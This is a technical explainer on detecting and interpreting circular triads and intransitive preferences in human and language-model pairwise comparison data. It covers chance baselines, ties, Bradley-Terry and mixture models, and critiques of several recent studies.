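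### When a perfect score means little

The last column of the table shows how often random answers would look perfectly consistent. With three items, this happens in 6 of the 8 possible sets of answers, and with four, in 24 of 64. In general, n items have n! rankings among 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible sets of answers. A perfect ranking is surprising at the usual 5% level only with six or more items, so even perfectly consistent answers from a single rater about three, four or five responses can't rule out coin flips by this test.

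If an analyst flags any rater with at least one circular triad, the chance of catching a rater who answers at random, called the test's power, is 25% with three items, 62.5% with four and about 98% with six. R Documentation recommends exact probabilities for small sets because its usual approximation may be wrong below eight items.

Economists face the same problem when they test whether a consumer's purchases fit any stable set of preferences. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed that they first work out how often a consumer who spends at random would fail the test. If random consumers rarely fail, passing is very little evidence that a real consumer has stable preferences.

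For example, suppose a shopper has $10 to spend on apples and bread on each of two days. Apples cost $1 and bread $2 on the first day, and the prices swap on the second. The shopper contradicts themselves if the two baskets differ and each was affordable on both days, because they have then chosen each basket over the other. This happens only if they spend at least two-thirds of the money on the more expensive food both times. A shopper who divides the money at random each day does so with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If the shopper's income doubled on the second day and prices stayed the same, random choices could never produce a contradiction.

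Bronars's method takes more work than the triad calculation because the test's power depends on the prices and incomes in each dataset, whereas with a complete set of forced choices, power depends only on the number of items.

### The invented dataset

Each prompt in the invented dataset has four responses, so coin flips would produce one circular triad per prompt on average, or 500 across the 500 prompts. The variance is 0.75 per prompt and 375 in total, so the standard deviation is 19. The raters produced 290 circular triads, nearly 11 standard deviations below the expected number. This easily rules out coin flips, which the results from a single prompt could not have done.

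The labels are therefore not pure noise, but this comparison shows nothing more. Raters who ranked the responses perfectly on 210 prompts and flipped coins on the other 290 would also produce about 290 circular triads. The repeated comparisons count against that explanation, because such raters would reverse themselves on 29% of repeats rather than the observed 18%. The triad count alone can't rule it out, nor can it show whether any of the 290 circular triads reflect cyclic preferences, which requires a comparison with the single-ranking baseline.

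The standard deviation of 19 describes how much the count would vary if raters flipped coins, so it is not a margin of error around 290. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows that for large sets the count can vary much more when the items differ in quality. In one of its examples, the better item wins every comparison with the same probability. With 100 items and a probability of 90%, the paper's formula gives a standard deviation of about 690, compared with 174 for coin flips, even though the expected count is only about 14,600, compared with 40,400 for coin flips.

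A simple way to get a margin of error for the invented dataset is to resample whole prompts. The analyst draws 500 prompts at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and adds up their circular triads. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and uses the middle 95% of the totals as the interval. Suppose 300 prompts had no circular triads, 110 had one and 90 had two, for a total of 290. The interval would run from about 256 to 324.

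Resampling individual triads would be wrong because the four triads from one prompt share labels and a rater. In this example, the resulting interval of 259 to 321 would be only slightly too narrow, but the error could be larger with more responses per prompt. If each rater handled many prompts and some raters were much more careful than others, resampling raters would be better.

### Data in which cycles cannot appear

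Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so they contain no triads and cannot contain a circular one. Comparing responses across prompts would not help, because those responses answer different questions.

Pairs derived from scores, like those derived from rankings, cannot contain cycles, because if A outscores B and B outscores C, A must outscore C. SHP-2, a large collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, uses pairs of this kind. It counts comment A as preferred to comment B if A has the higher score despite being newer, and it supplies most of the source material for LFQA-HP-1M, a dataset of 1.3 million comparisons between long answers (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026, *LFQA-HP-1M*). Even if thousands of readers voted at random, the resulting pairs would contain no circular triads.

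A position habit can also produce a perfect ranking if the display order is fixed. Suppose the software shows each pair from responses A, B, C and D in that order, with the earlier one on the left. A rater who always clicks on the left will choose A three times, B twice, C once and D never, so ζ is 1 even if the rater read none of the responses. If the software draws the order at random for each pair, the same habit makes the choices random and produces an average of one circular triad per prompt.

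The baseline can mislead in the other direction too. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a model in which items belong to three equal groups that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, while items from the same group win against each other at random. A rater with these preferences would produce circular triads at exactly the coin-flip rate of 25%:

- Three items come from three different groups 2/9 of the time, and always form a cycle.
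- All three come from the same group 1/9 of the time, and form a cycle in a quarter of those cases.
- Two come from one group and one from another 6/9 of the time, and never form a cycle.

The total is 2/9 + 1/36 = 1/4, the same as for a coin-flipper. But this rater has firm preferences on two-thirds of pairs and would reverse on only about 17% of repeats, whereas a coin-flipper would reverse on 50%. A count near the baseline is therefore a reason to repeat some comparisons before dismissing the labels as random.

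### Ties lower the chance of a strict cycle

The 25% baseline assumes a forced choice. If raters can also answer "no preference", three pairs have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sets of answers. Only two are strict cycles, in which the rater picks a winner in every pair. A rater who picks uniformly at random among the three answers will therefore produce a strict cycle on 2/27, or 7.4%, of triads.

Someone who compared this rater with the usual baseline would see 70% fewer contradictions than chance predicts and conclude that the answers reflected real preferences. More generally, if a random rater declares a tie with probability t, the chance of a strict cycle is (1 − t)³/4. Even a 10% tie rate would lower that chance from 25% to 18%.

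The chance level also depends on what counts as a contradiction. An analyst might also count answers such as "A equals B, B equals C, but A beats C", which no ranking with ties can reproduce. Of the 27 possible sets of answers, 13 fit a ranking with ties and 14 do not, so the chance level under this definition is 52%. A third option is to count only the triads in which the rater picked a winner in all three pairs, which restores the 25% baseline but discards every triad with a tie.

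The number of contradictions expected from random answers depends on how often raters declare ties, so analysts who allow ties should report how often raters used them. Iida (2009), in *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix*, avoids this problem by applying Kendall and Babington Smith's test to comparison tables without ties.

### Testing language models on triage

Language models can make thousands of comparisons cheaply, so it is practical to measure ζ on large sets. *Can LLMs Rank?* asked three small open-weight models to choose which of two people needed help more urgently. The cases were 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought homeless services in St. Louis, and 500 patients from a Boston emergency department's records. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all well behind current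 ones.

The 325 single adults alone form 52,650 pairs, so the researchers sampled 40% of the pairs in each set. This leaves many triads incomplete. All three pairs of a triad are in the sample with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%, which still gives about 363,000 complete triads for the single adults. If r is the share of these that are circular, the estimate of ζ is

ζ ≈ 1 − r × C(n,3)/T_max

The last factor approaches 4 as n grows, so for large sets ζ is close to 1 − 4r. The estimate works because the random sample of pairs does not depend on the models' answers. One equation in the paper defines r as the number of circular triads divided by C(n,2), the number of pairs, but the divisor should be C(n,3), the number of triads, as in the formulas that follow.

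To measure stability, the researchers ran the whole procedure twice and compared the two final rankings. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.92 means the rankings agree on 96% of pairs.

A program can score high on one of these measures and low on the other. One that generates a new random ranking for each run and answers accordingly would have a ζ of 1 and a τ near 0, while one that always gives the same contradictory answers to the same pairs could have a low ζ and a τ of 1. On all four sets in the study, Llama had the highest ζ and Qwen had the highest τ. Each cell below gives ζ, averaged over the two runs, followed by τ.

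| Cases | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.917, 0.923 | 0.851, 0.887 | 0.839, 0.925 |
| Families | 0.867, 0.880 | 0.815, 0.885 | 0.793, 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900, 0.895 | 0.839, 0.896 | 0.819, 0.897 |

On sets this large, coin flips would give a ζ below 0.01, so all three models' answers are far from random. Llama's ζ of 0.917 for young people means that about 2% of triads were circular, compared with 4% for Qwen. Llama's lead in ζ seems reliable because it is large on every set and the two runs gave almost identical values.

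Qwen's lead in τ is less convincing. It was clear for families but only 0.001 for young people, and for emergency patients all three models were within 0.002 of each other. Each model had only one pair of runs per set, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The two runs also sampled different pairs, so τ does not measure whether a model gives the same answer twice. The rankings would differ somewhat even if the model never changed an answer. In one simulation, the researchers repeatedly sampled pairs from a fixed set of answers about 30 items. With 20% of the pairs, τ between the resulting rankings was about 0.55, and it rose to 1 when every ranking used all the pairs. The estimate of ζ stayed near 0.86 throughout. The researchers recommend collecting more comparisons if ζ is high but τ is low. To measure the model's stability, they would need to ask it about the same pairs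 in both runs.

Another of the study's conclusions does not follow from its data. The researchers found that the share of circular triads stayed about the same in larger random subsets of the cases, whereas it should fall rapidly under their version of the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude from this that the language models' errors do not become rarer as the gap between two cases widens.

But a random triad from a random subset is a random triad from the full set, so the expected share of circular triads would be the same in every subset, whatever caused the errors. The share falls in the simulated data because each new item extends the range of scores, which adds many easy comparisons. Drawing more people from the same population does not do this. A better test would group the pairs by how far apart the two cases are in the final ranking and check whether circular triads are concentrated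 among close cases.

The simulations also contain a small error. The researchers state that they can make expected ζ as low as they like by adding noise, and they use targets from 0.1 to 0.9. But with 20 items, coin flips give an average ζ of 3/22 ≈ 0.136, so no amount of noise in their model would bring the average down to 0.1.

### Checking the denominator in LFQA-HP-1M

Jahan and colleagues tested three language models as judges of long answers and reported that 4.7% of GPT-4o's triads violated transitivity, compared with 12.2% of Llama-4-Scout's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5-flash's. These rates are for the models' judgments, not the human labels in the dataset.

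25% may be the wrong chance level for these figures, because Jahan and colleagues set some triads aside as "not testable". In their example, the judge compares A with B and then B with C, and picks B both times, so no answer about A and C could complete a cycle. The same is true if B loses both times, although they do not mention this case. They also don't state whether the untestable triads remain in the denominator, which affects the chance level.

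| Triads in the denominator | Circular by coin flip | Gemini's 15.3% as a share of chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 61% |
| All except those where B wins twice | 33% | 46% |
| Only those where B wins once and loses once | 50% | 31% |

Gemini's rate is below the coin-flip rate in every row, at more than half of it in the first row and less than a third in the last. GPT-4o does much better in every row, at between 9% and 19% of the coin-flip rate. The invented dataset's 14.5% is close to Gemini's 15.3%, but the two are comparable only if Jahan and colleagues counted all triads.

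Jahan and colleagues asked each model about every pair three times and kept the majority answer, which would remove some random errors before they could form a cycle. Cycles may therefore be more common with single answers, which are what most developers collect.

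## Telling real cycles from a noisy ranking

The invented dataset has 290 circular triads, far fewer than the 500 that coin flips would produce. That test is easy to pass, since even a rater who contradicted their own ranking on three labels in ten would produce about 420, four standard deviations below 500. The single-ranking baseline is a harder test because it gives the number expected from a rater who has a true ranking but makes random errors.

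### The rate from equal errors

Suppose a rater's true ranking of three responses is A, B, C, and each of the three labels is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The labels can form a cycle in two ways:

- Only the label for A and C is wrong, so the rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A. This has probability (1 − e)²e.
- The labels for A and B and for B and C are both wrong, and the label for A and C is right. This has probability e²(1 − e).

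The total is

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

An error rate of 50% gives the expected coin-flip rate of 25%. At lower error rates, most mistakes don't create a cycle. If only the label for A and B is wrong, for example, the three labels fit the ranking B, A, C. When the error rate is 10%, at least one label is wrong in 27% of triads, but only 9% of triads are circular.

Repeated comparisons reverse at the rate 2e(1 − e), so the expected share of circular triads is half the reversal rate. At the invented dataset's 18% reversal rate, the expected share is 9%, or 180 of 2,000 triads. Even if the true reversal rate were 22%, the top of its confidence interval, the expected number would be only 220. The observed 290 is well above both, but the 110 beyond the expected 180 are not necessarily cyclic preferences.

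### The same reversals from guessing

That conclusion fails if the 18% reversal rate comes from guesses on 36% of pairs instead of equal errors on all of them. Half of the guesses go against the true ranking, so 18% of all labels do. If the guessed pairs are scattered independently of their place in the ranking, the share of circular triads is

0.18 × 0.82 = 14.8%

This predicts 295 circular triads, almost exactly the observed number, from raters with no cyclic preferences at all.

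The two predictions differ because concentrating the errors on some pairs lowers the number of reversals but not the number of cycles, which depends on the average error rate however the errors are spread. Reversals fall because a pair with a 50% error rate reverses only half the time, which is the maximum. For scattered errors, the share of circular triads equals half the reversal rate plus the variance of the error rate across pairs. Guessing on 36% of pairs makes the error rate 50% on those pairs and zero on the rest. The variance is then 5.8%, which is the whole difference between 9% and 14.8%.

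Scattered guessing is unlikely, though, because people tend to guess when two responses are close. In a ranking of four responses, three of the six pairs are neighbours. If raters guess only on neighbours, they must guess on 72% of them to reach 36% overall. Half of those guesses are wrong, so 36% of the labels for neighbours are wrong. A triad of three consecutive responses becomes circular only if both of its neighbouring pairs have wrong labels, which happens 13% of the time. The other two triads each contain only one neighbouring pair, so they can never become circular. Across all four triads, the average rate is 6.5%, or 130 circular triads in total.

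Every row of this table describes raters with one ranking per prompt and an 18% reversal rate.

| Where the inconsistency falls | Expected circular triads |
|---|---|
| Guesses on 36% of pairs, scattered | 295 |
| Guesses on 50% of neighbours, 25% of pairs two places apart and 16% of pairs three places apart | 206 |
| Equal errors of 10% on every pair | 180 |
| Guesses on every pair of 36% of prompts | 180 |
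| Guesses on 72% of neighbours only | 130 |
| Bradley–Terry model with equal gaps of 1.52 | 78 |

So 290 circular triads don't prove that preferences are cyclic, but they would be surprising if raters guessed mainly on close pairs. The repeated pairs can help distinguish this from scattered guessing. About 150 of the 300 should be neighbours in the ranking. If guessing is scattered, the reversal rate should be 18% at every distance. If raters guess only on neighbours, it should be 36% for neighbours and zero for the rest. The ranking used to sort the pairs should come from additional labels, since one estimated from the same six labels would inherit their errors.

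A more direct check is to have raters relabel the circular triads, but this has to be done at least twice. Suppose the triads come either from scattered guessing or from 10% errors plus a cyclic preference on 8.6% of triads. Both would produce about 290 circular triads, and if raters relabelled all three pairs in each, about 105 would come back as the same cycle. In a third round, about 44 of those 105 would return under guessing and 67 under cyclic preferences, because guesses are as likely to change as they were in the second round, while the label for a firm preference changes only by error. This assumes that raters do not remember their earlier answers.

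### Strong stochastic transitivity

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times in separate conversations, so its earlier answers can't influence later ones. This lets them estimate how often it prefers A to B and apply a stricter test than counting cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts about 90%, because the score gaps add. A rate of 75% would violate strong stochastic transitivity without producing a majority cycle.

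*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applied this test to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair of items within each of four 50-item sets. Two sets were for factual questions: which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two were for the questions of which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, a dilemma from the Moral Machine experiment. The researchers used four wordings of each question, showed each pair in both orders and required the model to pick one item.

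They first order the items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against all the others. For every three items i, j and k in that order, they then measure how far the third rate falls short:

deficit = max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0)

The rates of 70%, 80% and 75% give a deficit of 5 points. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 sets of three.

Sampling error alone makes this average positive. If all three true rates were 80%, the estimate for A against C would fall below at least one of the others about two-thirds of the time. To get a baseline, the researchers fit a curve that converts the difference between two items' Borda counts into a win rate. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls and gives 50% for a difference of zero. They use it to simulate 1,000 datasets with the same number of answers per pair (a bootstrap) and count how many have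 an average deficit at least as large as the one in the real data.

The real deficit was significantly larger than the baseline in nearly every combination of model and task. Pooling different wordings or orders could have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess remained in all 28 combinations of model and task, but its size varied widely. The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter in practice.

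The controls may have missed a bias towards certain letters. The models answered by naming a letter randomly assigned to each item. As printed, the procedure draws the two letters once per pair and keeps them for every wording and order. Suppose a model picks the earlier letter 60% of the time when two jokes are equally good. Among three such jokes, the letters will favour the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, or the reverse, in a quarter of cases. This produces a stable cycle unrelated to humour. Fixing the wording and order would not remove it, but drawing new letters for every question would. The researchers mention a separate test for letter effects but did not run it.

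### One ranking can fail the test

Strong stochastic transitivity follows from a single list of scores if the noise has the same distribution for every item, but it can fail if some items have noisier scores than others. The test therefore does not support Chawla and colleagues' broad conclusion that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the contradictions.

Suppose a rater's scores for three jokes vary around averages of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. Joke A is risky and sometimes falls flat, while B and C are two versions of the same mild pun. If the variation is normal and independent, then

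P(A over B) = Φ(1/√(3² + 0.1²)) = 63%

P(B over C) = Φ(1/√(0.1² + 0.1²)) ≈ 100%

P(A over C) = Φ(2/√(3² + 0.1²)) = 75%

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last rate to be almost 100%, so it falls 25 points short. Yet the rater's majority preference on every pair follows a single list of average scores. If this rater labelled each pair once, 16% of such triads would be circular.

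Rejecting strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out Bradley–Terry and other models with equal noise, but not every model with one utility per item. A Thurstonian model can violate it if each item has its own variance. This matters for work such as the 2025 utility-engineering study, which fitted a Thurstonian model to language models' choices.

The baseline may also be less reliable when scores are far apart, because it uses differences in Borda count in place of differences in score, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together. Simulating answers from a Bradley–Terry model with widely and unevenly spaced scores would show how often the test rejects a real ranking. The study reports such simulations for its mixture model but not for the test.

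### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers come from several rankings, each free of cycles. In their mixture model, ranking k supplies an answer with probability π_k. It then behaves like a Bradley–Terry rater who sometimes flips a coin:

p_ij = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

The θ values are the scores in ranking k, and α_k is the chance of a coin flip. The fit allows up to five rankings and summarises their weights as an effective number, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight. Human answers to the moral dilemmas split into rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57. The ranking with the most weight favours protecting children and pregnant women, and the second favours protecting doctors and executives. Among the language models, Gemma 4 31B had one ranking on this task, and DeepSeek-R1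 14B had an effective number of 4.89.

The researchers checked whether the extra rankings were merely fitting noise by dividing the pairs into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. This is a demanding test because the fit uses no answers to the pairs being predicted. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most combinations, with or without coin flips, and its largest gains were on half-lives and moral dilemmas. It gained little or nothing on jokes and cities, so the extra rankings found there, for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities, are weak evidence that those models have several sets of preferences.

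The comparison also left out a single ranking with unequal noise, which can be impossible to tell apart from a mixture of rankings. The rater of the three jokes has exactly the same win rates as a mixture that ranks them A, B, C 63% of the time, B, A, C 12% of the time and B, C, A 25% of the time. In the study, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ranking. The researchers call this structured confusion about particular items, but a single ranking with a very uncertain score for Denver might describe it equally well.

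In eight of the 28 combinations, the fit puts nearly all the weight on one ranking, yet the test still rejects transitivity. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is the clearest case, with a single ranking and a median excess deficit of 7.7 points. A mixture of rankings cannot explain the deficit there, but unequal noise, letter effects or errors specific to certain pairs could. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish several rankings from correlated noise.

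### Cycles from raters who have none

Groups of people can produce cycles in the same way as a mixture of rankings. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use the classic example, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. With three raters, it looks like this:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
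|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three raters compare responses A, B and C. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can put every pair in the order the majority prefers if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every group of three responses is enough. In a simulation that divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the divisions produced a majority cycle. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

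That last result has limited relevance to practice. It assumes that raters draw their rankings at random from a distribution that does not favour any response too strongly. It also counts a set of responses as cyclic if it contains even one cycle, and 100 responses form 161,700 triads. A reward model that fails to represent one triad could still be right about nearly all the others.

Artificial cycles can also arise without majority voting. Suppose a developer sends each pair to one rater chosen at random from the three in the table. The chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 1/27. One-third of the triads would therefore be circular, compared with one-quarter if the raters had flipped coins.

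Analysts should count cycles within each rater before combining labels. In the invented dataset, one rater labelled all six pairs for each prompt, so the relevant rate was the 18% reversal rate. If six different raters had each labelled one pair, the relevant rate would have been the 26% disagreement between raters. With equal errors, the baseline would then rise from 9% to 13% of triads, or from 180 circular triads to 260, with no change in anyone's preferences.

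### Measuring the cyclic part

Counting circular triads ignores whether a majority is narrow or unanimous, but the Hodge decomposition uses the size of each preference. *Can LLMs Rank?* describes how it divides a set of comparisons into a gradient part that fits a single list of scores, a curl part that runs around triangles, and a harmonic part that runs around longer loops that triangles cannot account for. A single triangle has only gradient and curl parts.

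Suppose A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A and C are even. In log-odds, A leads B by 2, B leads C by 1, and C leads A by 0. If a single list of scores explained these leads, they would sum to zero around the triangle, but they sum to 3. Dividing that sum equally among the three sides gives a curl of 1 per side, and subtracting the curl from the leads leaves the gradient.

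| Comparison | Observed lead | Curl | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C over A | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The gradient column matches scores that put B and C level and A one unit above both. The squares of the observed leads add up to 5, with 3 from the curl and 2 from the gradient. By this measure, the preferences on this triangle are 60% cyclic, although they do not form a strict majority cycle.

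Bradley–Terry preferences have no curl in log-odds, but they can have some on other scales. In the extreme case of one label per pair, with each label counted as a lead of 1, a perfectly consistent triad has leads of 1, 1 and −1, and the curl accounts for 11% of their sum of squares. Sampling error can also produce curl. With 100 answers per pair, the total of 3 in the example has a standard error of about 0.43, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With 10 answers per pair, the standard error is about 1.4 and the evidence is much weaker. The unequal noise in the joke example would produce curl too, so even a reliable curl does not prove that a rater has cyclic preferences.

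### What studies of language model judges found

*Can LLMs Rank?* reviews several studies of language models as judges and finds that intransitivity is common, varies between models and tasks, and is worse for weaker judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) examined how intransitivity relates to closeness in response quality in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare responses from three systems at a time. They averaged each judge's preferences over both display orders and counted the instructions on which those preferences were intransitive.

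| Systems compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were inconsistent about twice as often when all three systems were close. Xu and colleagues suggest that when responses are similar, the judge may apply criteria that favour A over B, B over C and C over A. But a single ranking with noise would also produce this pattern. A Bradley–Terry rater produces circular triads 2.8% of the time when neighbouring scores are 2 apart, 12.7% when they are 1 apart and 25% when they are equal. The increase among close systems is therefore not evidence for cyclic preferences over noise.

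GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to the coin-flip rate throughout. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed its choice in at least one of the three comparisons. If position determines the choice, averaging over both orders leaves a preference near 50%, and a tiny difference determines the winner.

Some of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions appeared on instructions where none of its three choices changed with the order, so position habit was not the only cause. That does not establish a cyclic preference, though. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so a mistake about one pair would usually recur too. In the factual tasks in Chawla and colleagues' study, for example, cities have a true order by population, so a model that contradicts itself about them is wrong about at least one pair, however often it repeats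 the answer. Testing a near-deterministic judge for real cycles requires rewording the question and checking whether the same cycle returns.

The contradictions largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, and they found no majority cycles among 20 systems. They did find what they call soft non-transitivity. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but the actual rate was 72%. The higher rate satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so this example shows only that the scores did not add up exactly. Such differences can still affect a leaderboard that compares every system with one fixed opponent. When the researchers tried each of the 20 systems as that opponent, only 20% of the systems kept the same position every time.

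### Models that can represent a cycle

If a rater's cycles remain after these checks, no reward model with a single score per response can reproduce them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general preference model that gives each response a list of coordinates. In the simplest version, a response is a point (a, b) on a plane, and the log-odds that the rater prefers it to a response at (c, d) are ad − bc. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, as it should.

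Three points spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle. Each leads the next by 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every response has the same second coordinate, the lead depends only on the difference between the first coordinates, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

On four cyclic datasets, Zhang and colleagues' model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. They describe the Bradley–Terry model as behaving like a random guess, but a model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right. It is therefore fairer to compare the 63% with a maximum of 67%.

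The researchers constructed these datasets to contain cycles, so the datasets don't show how common cyclic preferences are. They started with UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and searched for sets of responses that would form a cycle if the criterion changed from one pair to the next. Nobody had expressed any of these cycles as a whole. In their example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. On honesty alone, the order is C, A, B. The search produced 216 to 363 examples per dataset.

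The general model also scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With a small base model, Gemma-2B, it averaged 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. Each RewardBench item pairs two responses with an agreed answer about which is better, so the test contains no cycles. The gain must come from something else, such as the extra flexibility of several coordinates.

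## What happens when raters cannot say "no preference"

The raters in the invented dataset had to pick a response in all 3,000 pairs, even when they had no preference. A forced choice gives "they're equally good", "I can't see a difference" and "I can't decide" the same label as a firm preference. Guessing on 36% of pairs would explain the raters' 18% reversal rate, and it would also explain their 290 circular triads if the guesses were scattered. A developer can check this explanation by letting some raters answer "no preference".

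### Three reasons for having no preference

Two responses may be equally good, such as two polite greetings with different wording, or they may differ by too little for the rater to notice. Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect the just-noticeable difference. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as judges, compares detecting such small differences to telling neighbouring shades apart on a gradient from yellow to orange.

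A rater may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still see that A is better than C, because small differences can add up. If ties are available, this rater will answer "A equals B, B equals C, A beats C". Those answers fit no ranking, but the rater has not made a mistake. If ties are not available, the rater has to guess at random on the two close pairs. A quarter of the time, the rater will pick B over A and C over B, which forms a circular triad with A over C.

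The rater may also see a large difference between the responses and still be torn. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give the example of a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 people. They contrast this with indifference, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In chatbot data, a user might ask whether their first novel is ready for publishers. If one response is honest about the novel's flaws and the other is encouraging, a rater who cares about both honesty and kindness may be torn.

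A rater who has to choose without a clear preference may find the responses equally good, be torn between values such as honesty and kindness, or miss a small difference. One way to tell these cases apart is to improve one response slightly, for example by correcting a typo. If the responses were equally good, the rater should now prefer the corrected one. If the rater was torn between honesty and kindness, the correction will not settle the choice. If the original difference was too small to notice, highlighting the words that differ may help the rater see it.

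Repeating the comparison is less informative, because a rater might guess in all three cases. Some raters also settle conflicts with a fixed rule, such as "honesty first", so they give the same answer every time and their labels look like firm preferences.

### How many ties to expect

Suppose two raters agree perfectly except on a share u of pairs, which both find equal and guess independently. They agree on all of the other pairs and half of the guessed ones:

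agreement = (1 − u) + u/2 = 1 − u/2

If each rater picks the left response half the time, kappa is 1 − u. With u at 36%, the raters would agree on 82% of pairs and have a kappa of 0.64. Agreement in the invented dataset is eight percentage points lower. Under the guessing explanation, the difference comes from pairs on which the raters have opposite preferences.

The guessing explanation predicts that raters would call about 36% of pairs ties if they could. If raters instead have a preference on every pair and make errors at the same 10% rate on each, they would call almost none of them ties. A random sample of 200 pairs would be enough to distinguish these explanations, since an observed tie rate of 36% would have a 95% interval of about 29% to 43%.

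The 300 repeated pairs allow a more specific test. Raters reversed their choice on 54 of them. If every reversal came from guessing, raters should call all 54 ties. They should also call about 54 of the other 246 ties, because two guesses match half the time.

A tie rate between these extremes would show how much of the inconsistency is error. If raters called 20% of pairs ties, guessing would explain 10 of the 18 percentage points of reversals. Errors on the remaining 80% of pairs would have to explain the other eight:

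2e(1 − e) = (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10

This gives an error rate of 5.3%, which repeated forced choices alone could not establish.

The calculation assumes that raters declare a tie only when they would otherwise guess, but a rater might also declare one when they lean slightly towards A. After each tie, the developer can check by asking which response the rater leans towards, then repeating the question later. A rater who is guessing should change their answer 50% of the time, whereas one who picks A 75% of the time should change it 37.5% of the time.

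### Two models that allow ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two standard extensions that do.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, starts from the just-noticeable difference. A judge perceives the gap between two scores with some random error, and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold. This gives

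P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − ln θ)

P(B over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − ln θ)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. The threshold is ln θ, where θ is at least 1. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

Davidson's model, from 1970, gives each outcome a weight and divides it by the sum of all three:

- A wins: exp(r(A))
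- B wins: exp(r(B))
- Tie: δ × exp((r(A) + r(B))/2)

Here equally good responses tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), and δ = 0 gives Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model both make ties most common between equally good items, but they differ in how they treat the choices that remain when an analyst drops the ties. In Davidson's model, these choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) point out in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. In Rao and Kupper's model, they exaggerate the gap between the items, because the judge chooses only when the perceived difference is large.

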